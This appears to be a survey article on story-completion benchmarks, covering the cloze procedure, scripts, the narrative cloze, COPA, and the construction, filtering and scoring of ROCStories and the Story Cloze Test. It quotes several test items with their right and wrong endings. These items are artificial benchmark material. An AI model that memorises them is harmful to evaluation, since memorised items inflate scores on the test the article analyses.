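# Story-completion benchmarks: ROCStories, the Story Cloze Test and what they show about common sense and narrative reasoning

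## Where story-completion tests came from

In a story-completion test, a computer program reads the opening of a short story and either picks an ending from several candidates or writes its own. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, use these tests to assess a program's knowledge of how everyday life usually goes. The best known is the Story Cloze Test of 2016, in which the program reads four sentences and chooses the fifth from two candidates. Its items come from ROCStories, a corpus, or collection, of about 100,000 five-sentence stories that online workers wrote about ordinary events. The test draws on a 1950s method for measuring how hard a text is to read and a 1970s theory of how people follow stories.

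### The cloze procedure

In a 1953 article in *Journalism Quarterly*, Wilson Taylor proposed a new way to measure a passage's readability: delete words at random and see how many of them readers can restore. If they restore most of them, the passage is easy. Taylor called this the cloze procedure, after "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern, such as a circle with a gap in it. In *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”*, a page of reading notes on the article, Matuschak (2022) stresses that the deletions are mechanical. In an ordinary fill-in-the-blank exam, the teacher instead chooses each blank to check a particular piece of knowledge.

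Others later used the procedure to test readers instead, and eventually programs. The knowledge it tests depends on which word is removed. *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2008) gives the example "I forgot to ___ the waitress for the good service". A reader can tell from the grammar that the blank holds a verb, but also has to know what customers do in restaurants to write "tip" or "thank".

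### Scripts

Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and the psychologist Robert Abelson also used restaurant visits as their usual example. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), they proposed that people store their knowledge of routine situations as scripts, which are stereotypical sequences of events with typical roles and props.

Schank had sketched the restaurant script two years earlier in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, from the customer's side. The customer enters, finds a table, sits down, reads the menu, orders, receives the food, eats it, asks for the check, tips, pays and leaves. Each action creates the conditions for the next, so the script is a causal chain. It can branch (in a cafeteria the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it), but the branches meet again at the points that define the situation, which for a restaurant are eating and paying.

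Scripts explain how readers understand more than a text states. In one of Schank's examples, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The phrase "the waitress" doesn't confuse readers, even though the story hasn't mentioned one before, because a waitress is part of the restaurant script. Readers also assume that John sat down and that the hamburger arrived.

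Schank also recognized that scripts can't explain how readers understand every story. In one example, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to go and get some arsenic. Readers have no script for poisoning someone to get a promotion, but they can work out what John intends from his goal and what they know about how people pursue goals. Schank called this kind of knowledge plans. The difference matters for any test built on stories, since a program could handle many restaurant stories using scripts alone and still fail to understand why John wants arsenic.

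In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) tested whether people really have scripts in their heads. They asked Stanford students to list what people generally do on common occasions. The 33 students who wrote about restaurants mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of those were unique to one student. In later experiments, people read stories built on such routines and tended to remember reading steps that the script implied but the story had left out. This is decent evidence that scripts shape memory. It comes from a narrow group, as Bower and colleagues acknowledge, and some of what Stanford undergraduates agreed on about restaurants is presumably local custom.

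### The narrative cloze test

Someone had to write each script by hand, one situation at a time, and the programs that used them were brittle. Chambers and Jurafsky, then both at Stanford, wanted a program to learn something similar from newspapers, without human labelling.

Their unit was the narrative chain, a partially ordered set of events that share one actor, the protagonist. Each event is a verb plus the protagonist's grammatical role in it, so "arrested X" and "X escaped" are two events in a chain about a fleeing suspect. "Partially ordered" means that the chain specifies which event comes first for some pairs but not for others.

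The program went through about a million news articles and counted how often two events involved the same participant. It then scored each pair by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur together with a shared participant, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each event alone. PMI is above zero when the two events occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so a verb doesn't score higher just because it is common. To guess what else happened in a story, the program adds up each candidate event's PMI with all the events it already has. Given the chain "X pleaded, X admits, convicted X", it ranked "sentenced X" first, followed by "paroled X" and "fired X".

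To measure how good the chains were, Chambers and Jurafsky borrowed Taylor's idea and deleted an event instead of a word. They called the result the narrative cloze. One of their examples yields this item:

X threw, pulled X, told X, ???, X completed

The text behind the example is about a football player called McCann, who threw two interceptions. Someone pulled him aside and told him he would start, and he then completed his first two passes. The missing event is "X start". The program ranks all of its roughly 9,000 candidates. Its score is the average position of the correct one across 740 such gaps from 69 news stories, so lower is better. The method that tracked the protagonist scored 1,160. The baseline, a simpler method used for comparison, only counted which verbs appeared in the same article, and scored 1,826.

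Most people would not fill that gap with "start" either. Chambers and Jurafsky offered the task as a way to compare programs, and did not claim that even humans could solve it. They expected a program with better knowledge of event sequences to rank the true event higher than a program with worse knowledge. That is reasonable as long as other factors have little effect on the score.

### Why the narrative cloze lost credit

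Pichotta and Mooney (2014), in *Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events*, tried a baseline that earlier work had not used. It ignores the story and always guesses the events that are most frequent in the training articles. The right answer was among its top ten guesses 29.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for an established script model that used the rest of the chain. Pichotta and Mooney's own model reached 33.6%, only 3.9 percentage points above the baseline that ignored the story.

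A year later, the comparison looked worse for the original PMI method. In *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015) tested it on 17,836 gaps, where it scored 11.6% against 29.5% for frequency alone. Their best result, 36.6%, came from a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. Here the "words" were events. Rudinger and colleagues concluded, without saying which, that either language models are the better way to learn scripts or the narrative cloze is the wrong way to measure script knowledge.

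Chambers (2017), in *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, argued that the test had changed without researchers noticing. In 2008, people extracted the chains by hand and counted each distinct event once. Later researchers used software to extract every chain from every article, including parsing errors and repetitions, and variants of "said" came to make up 20% of the data. In one of the paper's examples, five of a chain's ten events are "X said". If each event is removed in turn, a program that always answers "said" is right half the time. Under the 2008 rules, the chain would have only six events, and the program would be right once in six, or 17% of the time.

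This also explains why PMI, a measure that discounts common verbs, did poorly on a test that had come to reward them. In Chambers's rerun, the PMI method had the right answer among its top fifty guesses only 3.8% of the time. When he made it ignore rare events, that rose to 39.1%, which was better than pure frequency but still below a simple language model's 46.5%. Because one frequency setting changed the score tenfold, the score is hard to treat as a measure of a program's knowledge of stories.

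So some of the problems came from the later versions, not the original design. But Pichotta and Mooney pointed out a flaw that careful hand-picking would not fix. Writers leave out what readers can infer, so a writer may say that John ordered lasagna and left a big tip without saying that he ate it. A test made by deleting stated events can never have "John ate lasagna" as its answer, though this is the sort of inference that scripts were supposed to explain. There was also no human score for comparison, so nobody could tell how far a program was from understanding anything.

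By 2016 Chambers had joined the group that built a replacement, the Story Cloze Test. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) complained that models were often learning to beat a shallow test instead of learning common sense. Their test always deletes the whole last sentence of a story, and people can solve it.

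### COPA and the two-choice format

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon had already introduced a test with two possible answers in 2011, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA. Gordon's official page for the test, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, describes 1,000 questions about everyday causes and effects, half for developing a system and half for testing it. In one question, a man broke his toe, and the system must choose whether the cause was that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Both alternatives are ordinary sentences related to feet, so only the causal link to the broken toe decides between them. Each COPA question tests just one such link, though, with no story to keep track of.

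COPA is a benchmark, a fixed set of items with agreed answers on which researchers can compare systems. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Chance level, the average accuracy of random guessing, is 50% when each item has two alternatives. On 500 questions, a guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a system that scores 52% may well be guessing.

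A system's score also depends on how it was trained. A modern language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict words across a very large body of text, without preparing for any particular test. Researchers may then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of the task, such as stories with the correct ending marked. If they skip fine-tuning and give the model no labelled examples, the result is called zero-shot. Fine-tuned and zero-shot scores on the same benchmark are not directly comparable, because fine-tuning can teach a model patterns specific to the test as well as the skill it is meant to measure.

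### Common sense, coherence and narrative reasoning

Writers often conflate three terms that recur in work on these tests. Common-sense knowledge is what most people know about everyday events, objects and motives but leave unsaid. Coherence is the way a text's sentences fit together through shared characters, causes, time and topic. Narrative reasoning is what a reader does when drawing conclusions about a story from the order, causes and aims of its events, not just by matching words or mood.

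A sample item in *Story Cloze Evaluator* (Mostafazadeh, Vanderwende and colleagues, 2016) helps to distinguish them. Gina misplaces her phone at her grandparents' house. It is not in the living room. She realises she was in the car earlier, grabs her dad's keys and runs outside. In the right ending, she finds the phone in the car.

It is common-sense knowledge that people leave phones in cars and that keys open cars, and both facts hold outside Gina's story. If the story's last sentence were "The bakery opened at six," the text would lose its coherence, and a program could notice this just by checking that neither Gina nor the phone appears. The ending "Gina went to see if her phone was in the living room" keeps the character and the topic, and a living room is a sensible place to look for a lost phone. It fails because she has already ruled out the living room and has just run outside with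 the car keys. Seeing that takes narrative reasoning, since the reader has to use the order of events and what Gina is trying to do.

### Choosing an ending and writing one

In story completion, a system either chooses between endings that someone else wrote or writes its own. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) similarly sort narrative-understanding tasks into multiple choice and free-form text completion in their survey, *Are NLP Models Good at Tracing Thoughts*. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues intended ROCStories for both uses, as a source of knowledge about events and as training material for programs that tell stories.

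Choosing an ending is far easier to score than writing one, because each item has one correct answer and a computer can count the correct choices. A written ending has no single correct answer. Gina could find her phone under the car seat, or find the car empty and start to panic, and either ending would be acceptable. Researchers therefore need human judges, or an automatic measure that replaces them imperfectly. A language model built to write stories can also take the multiple-choice test, by computing the probability of each of the two endings and picking the more probable one. A high score shows that the model can pick the better of two endings it is given, which is a weaker achievement than writing a good one.

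## How ROCStories and the Story Cloze Test were made

The newspaper articles used for the narrative cloze contain little about everyday life. Personal blogs contain plenty, but that information is hard to extract. Mostafazadeh and colleagues quote a blogger who describes an interesting day in the studio, mentions taking pictures, and then turns to why biographies are worth reading. A program would struggle to learn anything about studios from this. The researchers therefore paid people to write new stories, and later paid other people to write the endings for the test.

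Mostafazadeh and colleagues defined a story loosely, as a set of causally linked events with some shared characters. Traditional definitions also require a plot, in which a character pursues a goal and meets obstacles. The researchers dropped that requirement because they didn't care how dramatic or entertaining the stories were.

### Instructions to the writers

The writers worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a series of pilots, three people checked the submissions for incoherent, fictional or offensive stories and revised the instructions until they agreed on the next version. Writers produced the best stories when they could choose any topic.

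The final instructions required a title and five sentences of at most 70 characters each. The story had to be realistic and have a clear beginning and end, with something happening in between and nothing irrelevant. Writers had to avoid quotations and slang.

Accepted and rejected examples illustrated these rules. In one rejected story, a puppy who thinks he is a great basketball player challenges a kitten, who practises hard and beats him by 40 points. The accepted version has the same events, but the players are Bill and Sam. Another rejected story begins "I am happy with my life" and then lists good qualities, so nothing happens. A description of a city's concerts and museums is rejected for the same reason, while a story about a family whose beach house washes away in a hurricane is accepted.

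The rule against irrelevant details is the subtlest. In one example, Miley, a middle school student, cheats in an exam and tries to hide it from her parents, who find out and ground her for a month. In the rejected version, the second sentence is that she lived in an apartment, and in the accepted version, it is that she usually got good grades. Both sentences are plausible and about Miley, but only her grades are relevant to the cheating. Stories written this way are convenient for studying causes because almost every sentence matters to what follows, but they are also tidier than the stories people usually tell.

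Before writing, each worker had to pass a short test by judging whether five sample stories were acceptable. Mostafazadeh and colleagues also browsed the submissions, sent detailed feedback, and often paid the best writers bonuses to encourage them to write every day.

### The corpus

In the first round, 932 people submitted 49,895 stories, and the researchers approved 49,255 of them. They paid an average of 26 cents a story, so the approved stories cost about $12,800. The median working time was just over two minutes.

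Writers contributed about 53 stories on average, but one person wrote 3,057, or 6% of the corpus. "Common sense" in this corpus therefore means what a self-selected group of online workers considered ordinary life, weighted toward those who wrote the most.

The stories cover a wide range of events. The two most frequent, "go" and "get", each make up less than 2% of the total. One sample on the University of Rochester's *Story Cloze Test and ROCStories Corpora* page, where anyone can request the data for free, is "Spaghetti Sauce". Tina cooks for her boyfriend, who eats the whole plate and says it is good. She then tastes it, finds it disgusting, and is touched that he pretended. To follow this, a reader has to know why someone would lie about a meal, which no restaurant script covers. The stories are also coherent enough that people could usually put a shuffled story's sentences back in order.

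In early 2017, the corpus grew to 98,159 stories. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017) collected the new stories in the same way and released the larger version for a competition on the test, described in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*. In her October 2017 slides, *Language Comprehension and Language Generation in Eventful Contexts*, Mostafazadeh reports that the corpus had more than 2,000 writers by then, one of whom had completed 4,057 tasks.

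### Two new endings for each story

To make the test, Mostafazadeh and colleagues took 13,500 stories at random from the first release and removed the fifth sentence of each, leaving four sentences as the context. A worker who saw only the context then wrote a right ending and a wrong ending. Each ending had to include at least one character from the story and be realistic and sensible when read alone. Without these rules, a program could have spotted many wrong endings because they were absurd or about someone else.

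The original fifth sentence doesn't appear in the test. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) prints all three endings for a story about John, who acts silly to impress a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him more. In the original ending, she is flattered and asks him on a date. In the new right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance. In the wrong ending, John is happy about being rejected.

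The endings came from 282 people, who earned 10 cents per pair. One of them wrote 1,461 pairs, or 11% of the total. Schwartz and colleagues point out that because the same person wrote both endings in a pair, a program can't find the answer by telling two authors' styles apart. But a person may write in a different style for the wrong ending, and this turned out to be a serious problem.

Here are two complete items from the finished test:

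| | Tom and Sheryl | Karen |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Tom and Sheryl have been together for two years. | Karen was assigned a roommate her first year of college. |
| Sentence 2 | One day, they went to a carnival together. | Her roommate asked her to go to a nearby city for a concert. |
| Sentence 3 | He won her several stuffed bears, and bought her funnel cakes. | Karen agreed happily. |
| Sentence 4 | When they reached the Ferris wheel, he got down on one knee. | The show was absolutely exhilarating. |
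| Right ending | Tom asked Sheryl to marry him. | Karen became good friends with her roommate. |
| Wrong ending | He wiped mud off of his boot. | Karen hated her roommate. |

The first item is a good one. Its wrong ending fits the fourth sentence taken literally, since a man who has just knelt might well wipe mud off his boot. To reject that ending, a reader has to know that people often propose by kneeling in front of their partner, and to connect this with the two years together and the romantic day out.

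Karen's story requires much less knowledge. Everything in the context is pleasant and the wrong ending contains the word "hated", so a program could choose correctly by matching the mood, without knowing anything about roommates or concerts. Both items count equally toward accuracy.

### The filter

Many of the 13,500 pairs were unclear or poorly written, so Mostafazadeh and colleagues had other workers check them. They joined each context to each of its endings, which gave 27,000 complete five-sentence stories. Three workers rated each story −1, 0 or 1, according to whether it made sense as a meaningful and coherent story. An item stayed in the test only if:

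- all three ratings of the story with the right ending were 1, and
- all three ratings of the story with the wrong ending were 0.

This left 3,742 items, or 28%. (The figure is 3,744 in a table in the same paper and on the project page.) The researchers randomly split the items into a validation set, for adjusting a system during development, and a test set, for the final score, with 1,871 items in each. They also removed the original versions of these stories from ROCStories to keep them out of the training data.

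Oddly, a wrong ending needed a rating of 0, not the lowest score, −1. The 2017 competition paper repeats the rule with 0, but *Story Cloze Evaluator*, the 2016 companion paper by Mostafazadeh and colleagues, gives the required rating as −1. None of the three papers explains what the values meant. Schwartz and colleagues take 0 to mean "neutral". If so, the filter kept wrong endings that raters found middling and threw out those they found plainly incoherent, even though the incoherent ones would have made the test clearer.

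The method for version 1.5, a revision of the test, suggests a better explanation. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) describe their filter as similar to the first. Their raters sorted stories into those that made complete sense, those that made sense until the last sentence, and those that made no sense for some other reason. If 1, 0 and −1 stood for these categories in 2016, a rating of 0 meant that only the ending spoiled the story, as a wrong ending should. This reading is likelier, though the 2016 papers don't confirm it.

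The reported human score of 100% is largely a result of the filtering. Mostafazadeh and colleagues removed every item on which even one rater disagreed, so the raters were bound to look perfect on the rest. They explain the score by saying that the checking left no borderline cases, but the 2016 paper describes no experiment in which new people chose between the endings.

New readers would probably score close to 100%, but nobody measured this in 2016. Their score would depend on why the other 72% of items failed. If each of the six ratings independently had the same probability p of matching the required value, an item would survive with probability p⁶, and a survival rate of 28% gives a p of about 0.81. The surviving items would then have passed by chance, and a new rater would still give an unexpected rating about one time in five. At the other extreme, if 28% of the items were perfectly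 clear and the rest had no chance of passing, new readers would get everything right. The truth is presumably nearer the second case, since the items must have differed in quality, and picking the better of two endings is easier than rating each alone.

The filter may also have made the test easier for programs. On other datasets, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the examples easiest for models were also the ones people agreed on most. Researchers still filter this way. For example, *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that drops every problem its human annotators got wrong.

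### Training stories without wrong endings

ROCStories contains 98,159 stories with their original endings but no wrong endings, so Schwartz and colleagues say it is not a training set in the usual sense. Its endings also differ from the right endings in the Story Cloze Test, because ROCStories writers were finishing their own stories, while other workers added the test's endings later. The ROCStories endings average 11 words, and the test's right endings average 8.75.

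One solution is to manufacture wrong endings. Roemmele, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017), in *An RNN-based Binary Classifier for the Story Cloze Test*, tried four ways of doing this. In one of their stories, Hal's dog breaks its leash and chases a cat, and Hal finally lures it back. The replacement endings were:

- the ending of a random story ("Tom was kicked out of the game.")
- a sentence repeated from the context ("A cat ran across their path.")
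- the ending of a similar story ("His dog had to wear a leg cast for weeks.")
- a sentence written by a language model ("When she woke up, she realized he had no dog noises.")

Training on random endings alone gave up to 63.2% accuracy on the test set, and training on a mixture of all four kinds gave 67.2%. Most of these endings are much easier to reject than the one where Tom wipes mud off his boot, so a program can learn to reject them without learning much about harder cases.

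The other solution was to train on the validation set, which has wrong endings written by people. Mostafazadeh and colleagues had meant it for tuning, but several of the 2017 systems learned from it directly. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) reports higher scores from training on its 1,871 items than on the whole corpus. Roemmele, whose system had used only ROCStories, later observed in a thesis that so few items seemed to help a great deal. A program trained on them can learn what makes an ending wrong, but it can also learn how Mechanical Turk workers write when asked for a wrong ending.

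### The first scores

Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried nine methods in 2016, along with the trivial one of always choosing the first ending. Several of them use vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A program can compare the vector c of a context with the vector e of an ending by their cosine:

cos(c, e) = (c · e) / (|c| × |e|)

The cosine is highest, at 1, when the two vectors point in the same direction. The program picks the ending with the higher value. These were the results on the test set:

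| Method | How it chooses an ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant choice | Always takes the first | 51.3% |
| Frequency | Main event gets more search-engine hits | 52.0% |
| Word overlap | Shares more words and phrases with the context | 49.4% |
| Sentiment, whole context | Closer in mood to all four sentences | 49.2% |
| Sentiment, last sentence | Closer in mood to the fourth sentence | 52.2% |
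| Word vectors | Average word vector is closer to the context's | 53.9% |
| Sentence vectors | Same comparison, with sentence vectors learned from over 11,000 books | 55.2% |
| Narrative chains, news | Events fit the character's chain better, judging by news articles | 47.8% |
| Narrative chains, ROCStories | Same, judging by ROCStories | 49.4% |
| Deep Structured Semantic Model | Vector is closer to the context's, after training on ROCStories | 58.5% |

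With 1,871 items, a guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Only the two general-purpose vector methods and the Deep Structured Semantic Model are clearly better than guessing. That model consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical settings. One network turns the context into a vector, and the other does the same for the ending. Training brings the vectors of a real story's context and ending close together.

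The narrative chains did no better than guessing, even when they were built from ROCStories. Mostafazadeh and colleagues attribute this to how little of each sentence the method uses. It uses only a verb and its grammatical relations, so it treats going to a homeless shelter the same as going to the beach.

Training on more stories barely improved the best model's score. When the organisers of the 2017 competition retrained it on all 98,159 stories, about twice as many as before, it answered 59.5% of the 1,871 questions correctly, roughly 19 more than it had previously.

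Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that shallow methods can't easily solve the test, and that progress would need richer representations of events and stories. They also thought it "safe to say" that any model that did well had some deeper understanding of stories.

The scores support the first conclusion only for the methods tested. Roemmele and colleagues reached 59.9%, level with the best neural model, just by counting which words tend to occur together in ROCStories. Three teams in the 2017 competition got 60–65% from sentiment alone, using word lists instead of the automatic classifier that had failed in 2016. The winning system reached 75.2%, and by November 2025 the top entry on the organisers' leaderboard, ROCNLP's *The Story Cloze Test*, stood at 93.4% on the same test set. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the baselines, because the failure of nine methods can't show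 what understanding is needed to succeed.

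## What choosing the right ending is supposed to prove

Mostafazadeh and colleagues inferred story understanding from a good score without spelling out the steps in between. They did say what they thought readers do: as a story develops, readers form expectations by common-sense inference. They also compared the test to textual entailment, an older exercise in which a program decides whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. On this view, the right ending follows from the context and the wrong one contradicts it. For a good score to show that a model makes such inferences, and can use them elsewhere, five premises have to hold:

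1. Nobody can tell the right ending from the wrong one without the context.
2. Using the context takes following events and their causes, beyond matching words or mood.
3. The knowledge that the model applies is about the world, not about how short stories usually go.
4. The model has neither met the items before nor learned regularities peculiar to them.
5. Success at a two-way choice carries over to writing endings, explaining them and reading longer stories.

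Not every item has to be perfect, because accuracy is an average. Suppose that cheap clues settle a share s of the items and that a program guesses on the rest. Its accuracy will be

s + (1 − s) / 2

Such a program needs clues that settle just over half the items to reach the 75.2% that won the 2017 competition, and 87% of them to reach 93.4%, the top score on the organisers' leaderboard. The higher score is therefore harder to attribute to clues alone, but how much harder depends on how common the clues are.

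Mostafazadeh and colleagues explicitly accepted that choosing the right ending should require the context. Their example of a bad item pairs "He was mad after he won" with "He was cheerful after he won", where the second is more probable whatever came before. They expected few such items, since each ending had to be sensible when read alone, but some got through. *Ask Me Anything* (2022), a paper on prompting language models, includes one about a sick roommate who sleeps all day and feels better by evening. In the wrong ending, she hopes that she will soon be sick again, which a reader can reject without the story. Such items are not rare, since the classifier that Schwartz and colleagues built got 72.4% of the test right from the endings alone.

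Other items need the context but hardly any understanding of it. *Sentiment Analysis and Lexical Cohesion for the Story Cloze Task* (Flor and Somasundaran, 2017) includes one in which Sam's new television won't turn on and Jeb comes over to look at it. In one ending Jeb plugs in the television, and in the other he turns on the microwave, so a program can choose correctly by looking for the word "television".

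Flor and Somasundaran built a program that relies mainly on mood. It uses a dictionary of emotional words to add up the positive and negative words in the context, then picks the ending that matches the context in being positive or negative overall. If a sentence opens with "luckily" or "unfortunately", that word overrides the others. This method chose the correct ending for 60.7% of the 1,610 test items that had enough emotional words for it to be applied.

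They deny that mood is a shallow clue, and they have a point. In one of their examples, Brad goes to the beach, makes a sand castle, jumps into the ocean and swims with small fish. None of these words is in the emotional dictionary, so a reader has to know that such a day is pleasant before matching it to a happy ending. But recognizing the mood takes almost no common sense when the story contains a word like "ecstatic".

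Stacey's story, also from Flor and Somasundaran, suits the test better. An SUV hits her car on her way to work. She is fine, but the car is destroyed. In the wrong ending, she gets back in the car and drives to work, and in the right one, she tells the police what happened. Word matching favours the wrong ending because it repeats "car" and "work". To reject it, a reader has to know that nobody can drive a destroyed car. Flor and Somasundaran acknowledge that their program can't reason this way.

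### Four items worked by hand

One way to judge how much a typical item demands is to find the least knowledge that would be enough to pick the right ending. The first two items below come from *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019). The item about Sammy comes from the 2017 competition paper, and the one about Jim comes from the original 2016 paper.

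| Story so far | Right ending | Wrong ending | Cheapest clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave has taken Gina's new pencils. She marches to his desk and yells. | Gina was very angry. | Gina was very calm. | Mood |
| Janet trains hard for a wrestling meet. She and her opponent do their best, and they tie. | Janet was content with the result. | Janet won the first place trophy. | Contradiction of the last sentence |
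| Sammy's coffee grinder is broken, so he puts the beans in a plastic bag and tries a hammer. | It worked for Sammy. | Sammy was not that much into coffee. | Success after effort |
| Jim runs up a $10,000 credit card debt in college and realises that he was foolish. | He makes a plan to pay off the debt. | He opens another credit card. | A lesson learned |

The two endings to Gina's story differ only in their last word, and neither is odd by itself, so choosing between them requires the context. But the only word of context required is "yelling". A program can ignore the theft and Dave's guilt, which explain why she is angry.

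In Janet's story, mood doesn't help, because both endings are pleasant. Cui and colleagues point out that the word "tie" is enough, since it conflicts with "won". Noticing the conflict takes a little more knowledge, but only of what a word means, not of how people behave. The story doesn't lead a reader to expect the right ending, either. After training so hard, Janet could easily have been disappointed with a tie. Her contentment is the right answer because the alternative is worse, which is often enough when there are only two choices. In both stories, the decisive word is in the fourth sentence. That fits Cui and colleagues' finding that leaving out any one of the first three sentences changed their best model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

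Sammy's item is harder to solve by matching words, because "coffee" appears only in the wrong ending. Someone who reasons about motives can solve it, because a man who takes a hammer to his coffee beans evidently wants coffee, and it would be strange to learn that he doesn't like it. Schank called this kind of inference from action to goal a plan. But a program could also choose the right ending without reasoning about motives, because when a character in a short story tries something in the second-to-last sentence, it usually works in the last.

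Matching words would also pick the wrong ending for Jim's item, since only that ending mentions a credit card. The right ending is clear because characters who admit a mistake near the end of a story usually change their behavior. Real people who regret their debts quite often borrow again, and a new card with a lower interest rate can even be part of a sensible repayment plan. The wrong ending is therefore possible as a fact about Jim, but it is a bad ending to the story because it undoes the lesson he has just learned.

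Researchers picked these items as illustrations, so they can't show how common each clue is across the test. Analyzing them by hand also shows only which clues would be enough to choose the right ending, and a model may have used better ones. Still, two of the four clues, success after effort and a lesson learned, are at least partly facts about stories.

### Story convention and world knowledge

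Readers jump to conclusions in stories that they wouldn't reach in life. Charniak and Goldman tried to explain why in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (2013, first presented in 1989). In one of their examples, Jack wants to kill himself, and the next sentence mentions an antique pistol that is a family heirloom. Readers seriously consider that he will use it, and Charniak and Goldman put the probability above 20%. If both facts were true of a friend, the pistol would be much weaker evidence, because it would be only one of many things around him.

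Charniak and Goldman assumed that people reason in the same way in both cases, but with one number set differently. Call it E, the probability, before any other evidence, that an object just mentioned is the one used in the character's plan. Let P be the probability that any given object is a pistol. If the plan does involve a pistol, the mentioned object can turn out to be a pistol in two ways: it is the one in the plan, with probability E, or it is an unrelated pistol, with probability of about P. Without that assumption about the plan, the probability is only about P. By Bayes' rule, which turns such comparisons into updated beliefs, learning that the object is a pistol therefore multiplies the probability of a plan with a pistol by about

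(E + P) / P = 1 + E / P

When E is far below P, as in life, the factor is close to 1 and the pistol barely changes the probability. When E equals P, the probability doubles. When E is many times P, as in a story, the reader jumps to a conclusion.

E is higher in stories because authors mention what matters. Suppose a writer is k times as likely to mention an object with a role in the plan as an arbitrary object. By Bayes' rule again, an object the writer mentions is k times as likely to have such a role as an arbitrary object. If a writer mentions 1% of the objects in a room but half of the ones the characters use, k is 50. Charniak and Goldman guessed that k is very large, though they admitted they had no real theory of what authors choose to mention.

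For ROCStories, k must be especially high, because the instructions banned irrelevant details. A reader who knows nothing about hammers can still tell that Sammy's hammer matters to the story. "It worked for Sammy" gives the result of using the hammer, while the ending about his taste in coffee ignores it. A model could learn from the corpus that the fifth sentence usually resolves what the fourth began, and this rule would help it with stories about coffee grinders, debts and wrestling.

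People also seem to use story conventions with these texts. Mostafazadeh and colleagues shuffled 50 randomly chosen stories and asked five people to put each one back in order. People placed the first and last sentences correctly about 96% of the time, and the three in the middle 86–91% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to the way stories usually introduce the characters at the start and conclude at the end. But randomly swapping neighbouring sentences would also produce part of the gap, because a middle sentence has two neighbours and so would be misplaced twice as often as a sentence at either end. The actual error rates were about 12% in the middle and 4% at the ends, a ratio of three rather than two, which leaves convention a modest role.

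There is also some evidence that invented stories differ from remembered ones. Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, studied 6,854 diary-like stories by online workers. Some described a recent experience, some retold it months later, and others were invented on the same topic. For each sentence, the researchers used the language model GPT-3 to compute

[log p(sentence | topic, earlier sentences) − log p(sentence | topic)] / sentence length

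Here p is the probability the model gives to the sentence, so the result measures how much the earlier sentences help to predict it. The average was highest for invented stories, lower for retold ones and lowest for recent memories. Sap and colleagues take this to mean that people who invent a story rely on shared expectations of how such events unfold.

This support is weaker than it looks. GPT-3 predicted all three types of story equally well when given the earlier sentences. The difference arose because sentences in invented stories were harder to predict from the topic alone. So the sentences of an invented story depend more on one another, but that doesn't make them more stereotyped. ROCStories writers could invent their stories or write from memory, as long as the result was realistic.

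Language models pick up storytelling conventions and sometimes overuse them. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared the overall shapes of stories by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Stories of gradual decline made up 14.6% of the human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while stories that fall, rise and fall again made up 9.3% and 1.7%. A model this biased toward happy endings would do well on Sammy's item even without any knowledge of hammers.

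The story about John, who acts silly to impress a woman at work, seems to have a right ending that fits story convention but is improbable in real life. She asks him on a date in the original ending and gives him a second chance in the test's right ending. Neither is likely, and a polite refusal seems more realistic, but the test doesn't offer one. Its wrong ending, in which he is happy about being rejected, is both a poor story ending and psychologically implausible.

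The rating process allowed this because raters judged only whether a story made sense, not how likely its events were. In most items, the right ending is probably also the likelier one, so a model that has learned storytelling conventions will usually choose the same ending as a model that has learned what tends to happen in life. To tell them apart, researchers would need items where the conventional ending is the less likely one. For instance, an item could pair "It worked for Sammy" with an ending in which the bag tears and the beans scatter across the floor, but the filter would have removed it because both endings make coherent stories.

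The test does require some common-sense knowledge, because story conventions are of little use without it. Even given the rule that characters learn from their mistakes, picking the ending that shows Jim has learned requires knowing that a repayment plan reduces debt and that a new credit card tends to increase it. But the items often require less of this knowledge than a full account of the events would, and they rarely require any sense of how probable an outcome is.

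In their 2017 competition paper, Mostafazadeh and colleagues couldn't say whether programs that read only the endings had found a quirk of the test or something general about how stories end. Either answer weakens the argument that high scores show understanding, because the programs would have learned about the test or about stories, not about the world.

### Construct validity

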